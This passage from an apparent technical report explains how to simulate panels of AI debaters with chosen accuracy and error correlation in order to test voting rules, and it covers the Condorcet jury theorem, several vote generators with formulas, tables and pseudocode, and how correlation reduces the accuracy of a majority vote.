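# Simulated debaters with set accuracy and correlation as a test of voting rules

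## Why simulate debaters with set accuracy and correlation

A panel of AI debaters is a group of language models that all answer the same question, often after several rounds of reading and criticising one another's answers. Because the debaters frequently disagree, whoever runs the panel uses an aggregation rule to turn their votes into one answer. The usual rule is majority voting. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also tried requiring consensus and weighting each vote by the confidence the model reported after the debate.

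Many researchers compare voting rules by simulating each debater as a random vote instead of using a language model. They set how often each vote is right and how strongly errors are correlated, draw votes for thousands of imaginary questions, and count how often each rule picks the right answer. The method is older than language models, and it depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

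### Accuracy, correlation and the joint distribution

Take two debaters, A and B, and ten questions. A 1 marks a right answer and a 0 a wrong one.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Debater B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A debater's accuracy, p, is the share of questions it gets right, so A and B both have p = 0.7. The pairwise correlation, ρ, is the Pearson correlation between the two rows, also called phi when the rows contain only zeros and ones. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, write it in terms of four counts: N₁₁ questions that both get right, N₀₀ that both get wrong, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ that only one gets right.

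ρ = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / √[(N₁₁+N₁₀)(N₀₁+N₀₀)(N₁₁+N₀₁)(N₁₀+N₀₀)]

Here that is (6×2 − 1×1)/√(7×3×7×3) = 11/21, or about 0.52. A value of 0 means that knowing whether A is right doesn't help you guess whether B is, and a value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. Kuncheva and Whitaker set the dependence in their simulations with a different statistic, Yule's Q, which has the same numerator but divides by N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁. Q for this table is 0.85, so a "dependence" in the older literature is not always a ρ.

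The joint distribution gives the probability of each pattern of right and wrong votes. Two debaters have four possible patterns, and five have 2⁵ = 32. Majority accuracy, M, is the total probability of the patterns in which more than half the debaters are right.

This report's standard example is a panel of five debaters, each with accuracy p = 0.7 and each pair with correlation ρ = 0.3. Any two debaters are both right with probability p² + ρp(1−p) = 0.49 + 0.063 = 0.553. They are both wrong with probability 0.09 + 0.063 = 0.153, compared with 0.09 if they were uncorrelated.

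### Condorcet's theorem and the independent panel

The case without correlation goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form. Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority, and each voter is right with the same probability p above one half, independently of the others. Then M rises as the (odd) number of voters grows and approaches 1.

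For five independent debaters at p = 0.7, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

M = 10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

So five debaters who are each wrong 30% of the time produce a majority that is wrong about 16% of the time.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof of why adding voters makes the majority more accurate when p exceeds one half. Two voters added to an odd panel can change the result only if the old panel split by a single vote. They correct a wrong majority if both vote right, and overturn a right majority if both vote wrong. When p exceeds one half, corrections are more common. Going from n = 2m+1 voters to n+2 adds exactly C(n,m)·[p(1−p)]^(m+1)·(2p−1) to M, where C(n,m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n. At p = 0.7 the first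 extra pair of debaters adds 0.084, the second 0.053 and the third 0.037, which takes M from 0.700 to 0.784, 0.837 and 0.874. Shteingart and colleagues also prove that no rule beats the majority here, provided that both answers are equally likely beforehand, so no rule can exceed 0.837 with five independent debaters at p = 0.7.

Real models break most of the premises. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists five: equal competence, voters who are right more often than wrong, independence, one vote each, and exactly two options. Many benchmarks offer more than two options, and on hard ones a model can be wrong more often than right. *PACE* (2026), which describes a debating panel by its accuracy and correlation, therefore warns that its two-option formula does not apply to a ten-option test where single answers are right less than half the time.

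The failure of independence matters most. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Their error rates were fairly similar, ranging from 0.282 to 0.356, and the mean pairwise correlation of their errors was 0.391. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would all be right on about 29 items in 1,000 and all wrong on about one in 25,000.

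Models' answers can be correlated even if the models never see one another's answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, voters who never interact are still correlated if the same things influence them, such as shared evidence or a shared way of framing the problem. Differences in difficulty between questions are enough to produce a correlation. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give an example with 14 advisers. If every adviser has a 0.7 chance of being right on every question, the majority is right with probability 0.938. If the chance is 0.51 on half of the questions and 0.89 on the other half, average accuracy is still 0.7 and the votes on any given question are still independent, but the majority's accuracy drops to 0.765. For five debaters, the same mixture lowers M from 0.837 to 0.754. The pairwise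 correlation measured across all the questions would be about 0.17.

Applying the theorem to each kind of question separately makes independence more believable, because everything the voters share is held fixed. But the Stanford entry argues that the other premise then fails, because some kinds of question are misleading and most voters do worse than chance on them.

### What a simulation allows

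It is hard to measure how much correlation alone hurts majority voting with real models, because making a panel less correlated means using different models, which have different accuracies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used datasets of up to 349 models, found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, especially when both models in a pair are accurate. Switching to another benchmark doesn't help, because that also changes the mix of easy and hard questions.

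*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, tested all ten possible panels of three from its five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. Three independent judges at that level would reach about 97%, so the paper is surely correct that the top judges share most of their errors. But nobody can reduce the correlation between those same three judges to 0.5 and rerun the vote.

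A simulation can change how strongly voters depend on one another while holding their accuracy fixed. Kuncheva and Whitaker did this with simulated teams of three, five and nine classifiers, whose accuracy they set near 0.6 or 0.7. All ten measures of diversity they tested closely tracked the majority's gain over the best single member, with rank correlations of at least 0.94 in absolute value. They then built 14,700 real three-classifier teams on breast cancer data, where accuracy and dependence both varied freely. For majority voting, none of the rank correlations they report exceeded 0.38. They had warned that the strong simulated result was partly due to how they built the teams, with equal accuracies, roughly equal dependence between pairs and an even spread of dependence levels. A simulation can therefore isolate an effect and still overstate how much it explains in real teams.

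A less obvious advantage of simulation is that the right answer is set before any vote. Kohli's answer key, by contrast, was the majority label of 100 human annotators, who disagreed considerably on some items. Where such a key is mistaken, it marks every model that answered correctly as wrong, which adds to the measured correlation.

The experimenter also knows the joint distribution, and can therefore compute the best possible rule, which picks the more probable answer given each pattern of votes. This upper limit isn't available for real panels. Kohli tried accuracy-weighted voting and Dawid–Skene, an algorithm that estimates each voter's error rates from the votes alone. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an imagined panel of independent voters. Kohli concludes that the bottleneck is the correlation rather than the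 voting rule. That is probably right, but perhaps no rule could match the independent panel using those votes, and 1,000 items are far too few to estimate the probabilities of all 512 patterns that nine judges can produce. We therefore don't know how close the tested methods came to the best achievable result. A simulated panel with a known joint distribution would let us measure this for that distribution.

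Simulation also allows much larger samples. Sasahara and colleagues drew 400,000 questions for each combination of panel size and correlation in their synthetic panels. An estimate of majority accuracy near 0.84 has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 questions and about 0.06 points with 400,000. Kohli's panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on the main dataset, a difference Kohli rightly treats as noise.

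### What the simulation leaves out

In the usual debate protocol, which *Debate or Vote* (2025) sets out, each model first answers alone, the models then exchange responses over several rounds, and a rule such as majority voting produces the final answer. The simulation covers only the last step. Simulated debaters give no reasons, read no one else's, and never change their answers, so the results are evidence about ways of combining votes but not about the discussion between models.

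Debate can change both how accurate the models are and how much their errors overlap. The simulation will not predict these changes, though an experimenter can give it the accuracy and correlation measured after a debate. This limitation matters less than it might, because most of the benefit seems to come from the vote. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debating before the vote added only about one percentage point over voting immediately for two of three model families, and no clear gain for the third.

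Recording each vote only as right or wrong also discards which wrong answer each mistaken debater chose. When there are several wrong answers, mistaken debaters may split among them, and the right answer can then win with less than half of the votes. They may also converge on one wrong answer, and the record can't distinguish the two cases.

### From juries to language models

Condorcet's successors worked for a long time on his theorem's assumption that votes are independent, and by around 1990 Boland and Ladha had extended the theorem to correlated votes. Simulating voters to compare rules came from machine learning, where researchers were combining classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Parker (2000) argued that controlled tests of combination methods are hard to run because nobody can specify the properties of real test data in advance. Parker instead built artificial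 classifiers from confusion matrices, tables of how often a classifier gives each label for each true label. In *Generating classifier outputs of fixed accuracy and diversity*, Kuncheva and Kountchev (2002) introduced a generator that also set the dependence between classifiers. A few years later, Greco, Impedovo and colleagues again made the case for simulation in *Generation of Sets of Synthetic Classifiers*, arguing that many combination methods are too complex for theory and that results from real data hold only for the conditions of the experiment.

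Language-model studies from 2025 and 2026 reused much of this, sometimes with little change. Kohli simulates a panel of independent judges as Parker did, using a confusion matrix for each judge at each level of difficulty and 10,000 simulated votes per item. The simulated panel had an accuracy of about 94%, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. *AGORA* (2026) introduces a new rule for combining model judges and tests it on synthetic data and three benchmarks.

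Other papers fit different models of correlated voting to real votes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies stock-market calls by three language models, gives each question its own random chance of a right answer, and the language models then vote independently given that chance. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a one-factor Gaussian model, in which a shared, normally distributed influence links the votes, and calibrates it on 28 language models across four tasks. Both voting models can have the same accuracy and correlation, so setting those two values does not determine which one to use.

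## How to generate votes with a chosen accuracy and correlation

The standard panel of five debaters has 32 possible patterns of right and wrong votes. To simulate it, an experimenter needs 32 probabilities that add up to 1 and produce five accuracies of 0.7 and ten pairwise correlations of 0.3. These conditions give 16 equations for 32 unknowns. Kaniovski (2008) points out in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem* that with three or more voters such a system typically has infinitely many solutions, if it has any.

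Choosing a generator means choosing one of the many vote distributions that fit the chosen accuracy and correlation. The choice matters because panels with the same pairwise correlation can differ in how often four or five debaters are wrong at once. Most generators also assume a reason why debaters are wrong together.

### One vote for everyone

The simplest generator needs only p, ρ and the number of debaters. For each question, the program decides at random whether the debaters will vote as a block. With probability ρ it draws a single vote, right with probability p, and gives it to everyone. Otherwise it draws a separate vote for each debater. Each debater is right with probability p in both cases, and two debaters are both right with probability

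ρp + (1−ρ)p² = p² + ρp(1−p),

which is exactly what a pairwise correlation of ρ requires.

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) use this shared draw in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* to study agents arranged in a tree, where each node takes a majority vote of the agents below it. They use it because copies of one model with the same prompt tend to share systematic failures. In the tree, ρ is the correlation between agents that report to the same node, and the correlation between agents on distant branches may differ.

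In the standard panel, all five debaters take their vote from the shared draw on 30% of questions, which makes them all right on 21% and all wrong on 9%. They vote independently on the other 70%. In total, all five are wrong on 9.2% of questions, compared with 0.2% in the independent panel.

Whenever this generator produces a shared failure, every debater votes wrong. That keeps the algebra simple, but it is probably too extreme for panels of different models. A shared draw with the correlation and error rates of Kohli's nine judges would make all nine wrong on at least 110 of 1,000 items, more than twice the 51 that Kohli observed.

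### Following an opinion leader

In the model of Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), a leader votes correctly with probability p. Each of the other debaters, independently of the rest, copies the leader's vote with probability π and otherwise relies on its own judgment, which is also right with probability p.

*Bridging Dependence* translates this model into an ordinary correlation. Once we know the leader's vote, the debaters' votes are independent, so two of them are linked only when both copy. That happens with probability π². The covariance of their votes is π²p(1−p), and dividing by the variance p(1−p) gives

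ρ = π².

Debaters who follow the leader 30% of the time therefore have a correlation of only 0.09. To reach ρ = 0.3, they must follow the leader 55% of the time. Each debater in the standard panel is then right with probability 0.86 when the leader is right and 0.32 when the leader is wrong, so a few debaters are usually right even when the leader is wrong.

The leader in this model is an outside influence and casts no vote. If the leader were one of the five debaters, its correlation with each follower would be π, while the correlation between two followers would still be π², so no π between 0 and 1 would make all ten pairs equally correlated. An average correlation of 0.3 would require π = 0.45, which gives 0.45 for the four pairs that include the leader and 0.20 for the other six.

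A leader of different accuracy changes both of the quantities that the experimenter wanted to control. With leader accuracy q, each debater's vote is right with probability μ = πq + (1−π)p, and the correlation is

ρ = π²q(1−q) / [μ(1−μ)].

If debaters are right 70% of the time when they judge alone, and follow a 90% accurate leader half of the time, their votes are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.14. To keep p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, an experimenter must also adjust the debaters' private accuracy. One solution is to have a leader who is right half the time and debaters who would be right 90% of the time alone but follow the leader on 50.2% of questions. Almost all the damage in that panel comes from the leader, yet its accuracy and correlation are the same as the standard panel's.

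*Bridging Dependence* shows that when debaters differ in accuracy, every pair of votes still has the same covariance but not the same correlation, because the votes have different variances. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *A set of efficient methods to generate high-dimensional binary data*, make the correlations equal by giving each debater its own probability of copying. The inputs are the accuracies p₁ to pₙ and one common correlation ρ. The lowest and highest accuracies are p_min and p_max.

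1. Set the accuracy of the shared vote to g = √(p_min·p_max) / [√(p_min·p_max) + √((1−p_min)(1−p_max))].
2. Set debater i's probability of copying to cᵢ = √(ρpᵢ(1−pᵢ) / [g(1−g)]).
3. Set its accuracy when it does not copy to sᵢ = (pᵢ − cᵢg)/(1 − cᵢ).
4. For each question, draw the shared vote, then let each debater copy it or vote alone.

For five debaters with accuracies from 0.6 to 0.8 and ρ = 0.3, the shared vote is right 71% of the time. The weakest debater copies it on 59% of questions and is right on 44% of the rest. The strongest copies it on 48% and is right on 88% of the rest. The weakest debater is therefore worse than a coin flip when it doesn't copy, an assumption few experimenters would make on purpose. With equal accuracies, g equals p and every cᵢ equals √ρ, so the method becomes the opinion-leader model.

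### Giving each question its own difficulty

Debaters can also fail together because some questions are harder than others, with no copying at all. In the beta-binomial generator, the program draws a success rate Θ for each question from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Each debater then votes independently and is right with probability Θ. The inputs are again p and ρ, and they fix the two parameters of the Beta distribution:

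α = p(1−ρ)/ρ and β = (1−p)(1−ρ)/ρ.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relations, written as p = α/(α+β) and ρ = 1/(α+β+1), to predict how accurate a majority of correlated votes will be.

The standard panel needs α = 1.63 and β = 0.7. The success rate has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and its density is highest close to 1. Most questions are easy for everyone, but on about 23% of all questions, each debater is more likely to be wrong than right.

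The correlation here comes entirely from variation in Θ. For any distribution of success rates, Beta or not, ρ equals the variance of Θ divided by p(1−p). In the previous section's even mixture of 0.51 and 0.89, the variance is 0.0361 and p(1−p) is 0.21, which gives the correlation of 0.17.

This generator best suits the case Yu and colleagues study, in which one model answers the same prompt many times. The sampled answers are independent for a given question, so any correlation across questions must come from differences in difficulty. Using the generator for different models means also assuming that each question is equally hard for every debater and that no two debaters are more alike than any other two.

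A process that doesn't involve question difficulty can produce the same votes. Kaniovski describes a model by Berg (1993) in which each voter's chance of being right depends on the votes already cast, as in draws from an urn. Suppose the urn starts with 1.63 "right" balls and 0.7 "wrong" balls (fractions are allowed), and one ball of the kind just drawn is added after each vote. The first debater is right with probability 0.7. The second is right with probability 0.79 if the first was right and 0.49 otherwise. Over many questions, the urn yields exactly the beta-binomial distribution. So a good fit between this generator and a real panel cannot show whether the models' votes are correlated because the same questions are hard for all of them or because earlier votes influenced later ones.

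### Cutting correlated scores at a threshold

The Gaussian copula is the most flexible of the common generators. It takes an accuracy for each debater and a full matrix of correlations. For every question, the program draws one normally distributed score per debater, with the chosen correlations between scores. It marks a debater correct if the score falls on the chosen side of a threshold, which is set to give that debater's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trace the method to Emrich and Piedmonte (1991).

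Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, apply it to language models. When every pair has the same latent correlation r, they build debater j's score as

Zⱼ = √r·U + √(1−r)·ξⱼ,

where U is a standard normal draw that all debaters share and ξⱼ is a private one. Debater j is wrong when Zⱼ falls below Φ⁻¹(εⱼ), where εⱼ is its error rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A low U makes the question hard for everyone, but a good private draw can still rescue a debater. The implied story is that failures come in degrees and add up from many small influences, some shared and some private.

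The experimenter sets r, the correlation between hidden scores, and r is larger than the correlation between the right/wrong records that result. Cutting a score at a threshold keeps only which side it fell on. Two debaters may have very similar scores that lie just on either side of the cut, and the record then counts them as disagreeing. For debaters with equal accuracy, the conversion is

ρ = [Φ₂(t, t; r) − p²] / [p(1−p)], with t = Φ⁻¹(p),

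where Φ₂(t, t; r) is the probability that two standard normal scores with correlation r both fall below t. At p = 0.7 the threshold is t = 0.524. With r = 0.30, both scores fall below it with probability 0.528, so ρ = (0.528 − 0.49)/0.21, or about 0.18. To get ρ = 0.30, r has to be about 0.475.

Yu and colleagues prove that ρ always rises with the latent correlation when accuracy is fixed. The conversion also depends on accuracy:

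| Accuracy p | ρ produced by r = 0.30 | r needed for ρ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

Raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9 while holding r at 0.30 therefore also lowers ρ by a third. Some of the improvement that seems to come from higher accuracy would actually come from lower correlation.

### What a correlation of 0.3 can mean

Turkmen and colleagues use ρ for the latent correlation, while Liu and colleagues use it for the correlation between right/wrong records. At an accuracy of 0.7, a ρ of 0.3 means that two debaters are both wrong on 12.8% of questions under the first definition and 15.3% under the second. Yu and colleagues distinguish the correlation between right/wrong records, which they can measure, from the correlation between the hidden scores and from a third correlation between the qualities of the reasoning paths.

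Yule's Q and the correlation between the answers themselves are two other scales. Suppose every question has two options, each correct half of the time. Two debaters with independent errors still tend to give the same answer, because both tend to be right. At p = 0.7, their answers have a correlation of 0.16 even though their errors are uncorrelated.

The following table sets each of these quantities to 0.3 for two debaters with p = 0.7.

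| Quantity set to 0.3 | Resulting ρ | Value needed for ρ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that all debaters share one vote | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Latent correlation in a Gaussian copula | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between answers, two equally likely options | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Yule's Q | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Probability of following an equally accurate outside leader | 0.09 | 0.55 |

If a paper reports "correlation 0.3" without stating which quantity was set to 0.3, readers can't compare it with other papers. If it also reports the accuracy and the generator, they can usually convert the number.

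### Writing down the pattern probabilities

For a small panel, the experimenter can calculate the probability of each pattern of votes directly. Bahadur (1961) showed how to write any joint distribution of right/wrong votes as the independent distribution multiplied by a correction. The correction has one correlation coefficient for each pair of debaters, each group of three, and so on up to the whole panel. A panel of five has 26 coefficients, ten of them for pairs. Experimenters usually set the other 16 to zero to avoid having to specify them.

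Kaniovski gives the resulting formula. Let zᵢ be √((1−p)/p) if debater i is right and −√(p/(1−p)) if it is wrong, so that each z has mean 0 and variance 1. Then

P(pattern) = P(pattern if independent) × [1 + ρ·Σ zᵢzⱼ],

with the sum running over all pairs. The program calculates all 32 probabilities and draws patterns from that list.

In the standard panel, the factor in brackets is 2.29 when all five debaters are right, 0.57 for four, 0.29 for three, 1.43 for two, 4 for one and 8 for none. Exactly two debaters are right on 18.9% of questions and exactly three on only 8.8%. There is no obvious reason why real models would behave this way. The dip at three makes the majority slightly less accurate than a single debater.

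The factor must not be negative, and this limits ρ. Kaniovski quotes Bahadur's exact bounds for n equally accurate voters:

−2(1−p) / [pn(n−1)] ≤ ρ ≤ 2p(1−p) / [(n−1)p(1−p) + 0.25 − γ].

Here γ is the smallest value of (t − (n−1)p − 0.5)² over the possible numbers t of right votes. For the standard panel the bounds are −0.043 and 0.42. The upper bound falls quickly as the panel grows:

| Debaters, each with p = 0.7 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 25 | 101 |
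|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ρ in the pairs-only formula | 0.42 | 0.296 | 0.219 | 0.081 | 0.020 |

So the formula can't produce ρ = 0.3 for seven debaters, although the shared draw, the beta-binomial and the copula all can. These limits come from the formula and don't mean that larger panels must be less correlated.

Kaniovski prefers numerical methods for modeling actual juries. One picks the highest-entropy distribution that matches the chosen accuracies and correlations, which is the one that adds the least structure beyond them. Another picks the matching distribution closest to the independent one. Both work even if the experimenter knows only some of the pairwise correlations. Neither explains why voters fail together, which is an advantage if the experimenter has no view on that.

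### Rearranging right and wrong votes

Older methods in the classifier literature, including the one in *Generating classifier outputs of fixed accuracy and diversity*, instead worked on the finished table of votes. Kuncheva and Whitaker describe a program of this kind, which takes the number of classifiers, the number of questions, the accuracy and a matrix of target Q values, one for each pair of classifiers.

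The program could not always produce the requested values of Q. Kuncheva and Whitaker requested 21 average values between −1 and 1, with 15 teams for each, and then had to sort the teams by their actual Q. They kept at most ten teams from each interval of width 0.1. No program could have reached some of the negative targets. Anyone who uses such a generator should report the dependence it achieved, since this may differ considerably from the requested value.

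Later generators in this line set kappa instead of Q. Kappa compares the observed disagreement between two records with the disagreement expected by chance. Kuncheva and Whitaker average it over pairs as κ = 1 − D/(2p̄(1−p̄)), where D is the average disagreement and p̄ is the average accuracy. If all debaters are equally accurate, κ equals the average ρ, so a target of κ = 0.3 needs no conversion to ρ, unlike a target of Q = 0.3.

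Greco and colleagues describe a procedure that is easy to do by hand. It starts with any table in which each classifier has the required number of correct answers. Each step picks a classifier and two questions, one that it got right and one that it got wrong, and swaps the two results. This keeps the classifier's accuracy the same but can change its overlap with the other classifiers. The step is repeated until the agreement is high or low enough.

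In the previous section's ten-question table, debaters A and B had a correlation of 0.52. Swapping B's results on questions 6 and 9 leaves B with seven right answers, but the debaters are now both right on only five questions and both wrong on one, so ρ drops to 0.05. For this pair, each such swap changes ρ by 1/[Np(1−p)], where N is the number of questions. That is 0.48 with ten questions and 0.005 with 1,000.

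Greco and colleagues measure agreement between the labels that classifiers give, so two classifiers also agree if they choose the same wrong label. A second operation adjusts this kind of agreement by making two different wrong labels identical or two identical wrong labels different. This changes how often wrong votes match without changing which votes are correct.

Rearranging gives each debater exactly the chosen accuracy in the finite sample, whereas the other generators only get close. But it provides no formula for the joint distribution, so an experimenter who wants the best possible rule would have to estimate the 32 pattern probabilities from the finished table. This works for five debaters but soon fails for larger panels.

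### Which combinations are impossible

Two debaters can have a correlation of 1 only if they are equally accurate. Suppose one is right on 60% of questions and the other on 90%. They can't both be right on more than 60%. Even if the stronger debater is right whenever the weaker one is, the correlation is only 0.41. Jiang and colleagues give the general limit, which they credit to Prentice (1988). For accuracies pᵢ < pⱼ,

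ρ ≤ √(pᵢ(1−pⱼ) / [pⱼ(1−pᵢ)]).

For accuracies of 0.7 and 0.9, the cap on correlation is 0.51, and for 0.7 and 0.8 it is 0.76. Their example requests a correlation of 0.9 for accuracies of 0.1 and 0.4. Both voters would then have to be right with probability 0.172, which is impossible because one of them is right only 10% of the time. A low correlation between a strong model and a weak one may therefore partly reflect this cap, so it does not show that the two models reason differently.

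Negative correlations have a limit that tightens as the panel grows, because each vote is either right or wrong, so three or more debaters cannot all disagree with one another. In a panel of five with accuracy 0.7, the average number of right votes is 3.5. Disagreement is greatest when three votes are right on half of the questions and four on the other half. Six of the ten pairs disagree when three votes are right, and four pairs disagree when four votes are right, so on average at most five pairs disagree. That corresponds to ρ = −0.19, the lowest correlation any generator can produce for this panel. For nine debaters with the same accuracy, the limit is −0.11.

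Individual generators may not reach the lowest possible correlation. Five normal scores can't all have a pairwise correlation below −0.25, so the copula can't produce votes with a correlation below ρ = −0.14 at this accuracy. The lower limit for the pairs-only Bahadur formula is −0.04. The shared draw, the beta-binomial and the opinion-leader model can't produce negative correlations.

When the correlations differ between pairs, they also have to be compatible with one another. If A's record has a correlation of 0.8 with B's, and B's has 0.8 with C's, then A's and C's records must also be correlated. The correlation matrix must be positive definite, which means that every weighted sum of the votes has positive variance. Jiang and colleagues stress that this condition and the pairwise caps are necessary but not sufficient in general. The two conditions are sufficient if all pairs share the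 same non-negative ρ, because the copying method above then always works.

### The copula in pseudocode

This version of the copula takes the desired ρ for each pair and finds the latent correlations itself.

```
INPUT  p[i]       accuracy of each debater
       rho[i,j]   wanted correlation of right/wrong records
       N          number of questions

for each debater i:
    t[i] = inverse_normal(p[i])

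for each pair i < j:
    both = p[i]*p[j] + rho[i,j]*sqrt(p[i]*(1-p[i])*p[j]*(1-p[j]))
    find r[i,j] between -1 and 1 such that
        bivariate_normal(t[i], t[j], r[i,j]) = both
    if there is none: stop, the pair is impossible

set r[j,i] = r[i,j] and r[i,i] = 1
if the matrix r is not positive definite: stop
L = cholesky(r)

for each question q = 1..N:
    z = L * (vector of independent standard normal draws)
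    for each debater i:
        right[q,i] = 1 if z[i] < t[i], else 0

CHECK  for each debater i:
           compare mean(right[.,i]) with p[i]
       for each pair i < j:
           compare pearson(right[.,i], right[.,j]) with rho[i,j]
```

Since ρ rises with r, bisection finds each latent correlation. Turkmen and colleagues count low scores as errors, while this code counts them as right answers. Both give the same distribution because the normal distribution is symmetric.

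The positive definiteness test is needed because each latent correlation is calculated separately, and the results may not form a valid correlation matrix even when some joint distribution with the requested ρ values exists. Jiang and colleagues list this as a drawback of the method, along with the computation needed to solve so many equations. Five debaters require only ten equations, but with hundreds of debaters the computing time matters more, and their copying method is much faster.

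To turn the right/wrong records into votes for rules that need actual answers, Turkmen and colleagues draw the true answer as +1 or −1 with equal probability and reverse its sign for each debater who is wrong. This assumes that a debater's errors don't depend on which answer is correct. A model that tends to say "true" when unsure would violate that assumption.

The check at the end takes a few lines of code and catches the most common mistake, entering ρ where the program expects r. At p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, this mistake produces a correlation near 0.18 instead of 0.30. The difference is clear even with 1,000 questions, where the measured correlation of one pair has a standard error of about 0.03. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.01. The standard error of a single debater's accuracy is about 0.014 with 1,000 questions and 0.005 with 10,000.

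Yu and colleagues estimate the correlation between two debaters as (s − p̄²) / (p̄(1−p̄)), where s is the share of questions both get right and p̄ is the average accuracy of the whole panel. This works for repeated samples from one model but is biased when debaters differ in accuracy. For example, two independent debaters with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8 would appear to have a correlation of −0.05. The Pearson correlation in the pseudocode avoids this bias by using each debater's own accuracy.

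### Model families

Real panels often include several models from one company, and these tend to share training data, architectures and failures. In an example from Turkmen and colleagues, a panel made up mostly of GPT models, with an average accuracy of 81%, answered a medical question incorrectly, while a panel drawn from four model families, with an average accuracy of 72%, answered it correctly. One question is weak evidence, but the example shows why a single ρ for all pairs may describe a panel poorly.

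In a copula, the experimenter can represent families by choosing one latent correlation within families, r_in, and a lower one between them, r_out. Each score then has three parts:

Z = √r_out·U + √(r_in − r_out)·F + √(1 − r_in)·ξ.

All debaters share U, members of the same family share F, and each debater has its own ξ. The formula requires r_in ≥ r_out ≥ 0.

If three debaters in the standard panel belong to one family and two to another, four of the ten pairs are within a family and six are between families. If U, F and ξ each contribute a third of the variance, so that Z = (U + F + ξ)/√3, then r_in is 2/3 and r_out is 1/3. At p = 0.7, these give vote correlations of ρ = 0.45 within families and 0.20 between them, with an average of 0.30 across all pairs.

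The copying methods can also represent families, for example by giving each family its own opinion leader. But if nothing links the leaders, debaters from different families are uncorrelated, which is unrealistic when they all face the same hard questions. Jiang and colleagues also have a slower version of their method that allows each pair of debaters to have its own non-negative correlation.

When a panel has families, the experimenter should check the within-family and between-family correlations separately. The average of 0.30 would look correct even if the program had ignored the families and given every pair the same correlation.

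## What correlation does to a majority vote

Correlation changes how much the number of correct votes varies from question to question, but not the average, which is 3.5 out of five in the standard panel at any ρ. The majority fails on questions where fewer than three debaters are right.

### The variance of the average vote

Let a vote count as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each vote then has variance p(1−p), and by the definition of ρ, any two votes have covariance ρp(1−p). The sum of n votes contains n variances and n(n−1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average vote:

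[np(1−p) + n(n−1)ρp(1−p)] / n² = p(1−p)(1+(n−1)ρ)/n.

For the standard panel this is 0.21 × 2.2/5 = 0.092, while five independent debaters would have 0.042. The average of m independent votes has variance 0.21/m, so it takes only 2.27 independent debaters to produce a variance of 0.092. This is the panel's effective number of voters, and in general it is

n / (1+(n−1)ρ).

A sixth debater raises the effective number from 2.27 to 2.40. Adding more debaters never raises it above 1/ρ, which is 3.33 here, because the covariances leave a variance of ρp(1−p) that averaging cannot remove. Yu and colleagues take the formula from survey statistics and use it to decide when to stop drawing repeated samples from one model. They stop when another sample would add less than 0.025 to the effective number, which means 16 samples at ρ = 0.3.

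The effective number predicts majority accuracy only roughly. It describes the spread of the average vote, but majority accuracy depends on how often that average falls below one half, which can differ between distributions with the same mean and variance. For an effective number of 2.27, interpolating between one and three independent debaters gives an estimated accuracy of about 0.753. At the same effective number, the beta-binomial generator gives 0.744 and the pairs-only Bahadur formula gives 0.678.

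### Three debaters

For three debaters, the beta-binomial generator gives a formula short enough to derive by hand. On a question with success rate Θ, two or three of them are right with probability 3Θ²(1−Θ) + Θ³ = 3Θ² − 2Θ³. Averaging over questions gives

M = 3E[Θ²] − 2E[Θ³].

E[Θ²] is the probability that two debaters are both right, which is p² + ρp(1−p), or p(p+ρ(1−p)). Accuracy and correlation do not determine E[Θ³], the probability that all three are right, so this is where the Beta distribution matters. For a Beta distribution,

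E[Θ³] = E[Θ²] × (α+2)/(α+β+2),

and with α = p(1−ρ)/ρ and β = (1−p)(1−ρ)/ρ the last fraction becomes (p(1−ρ)+2ρ)/(1+ρ). Substituting gives

M = p(p+ρ(1−p))(3−ρ−2p(1−ρ)) / (1+ρ).

At ρ = 0, M is p²(3−2p), the value for three independent debaters. At ρ = 1, it is p × 1 × 2/2 = p, as expected when all three always vote alike. *Unanimously Bullish* proves the formula and shows that, whenever p is between one half and 1, M falls steadily from the first value to the second as ρ rises.

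Subtracting p makes the effect of correlation easier to see:

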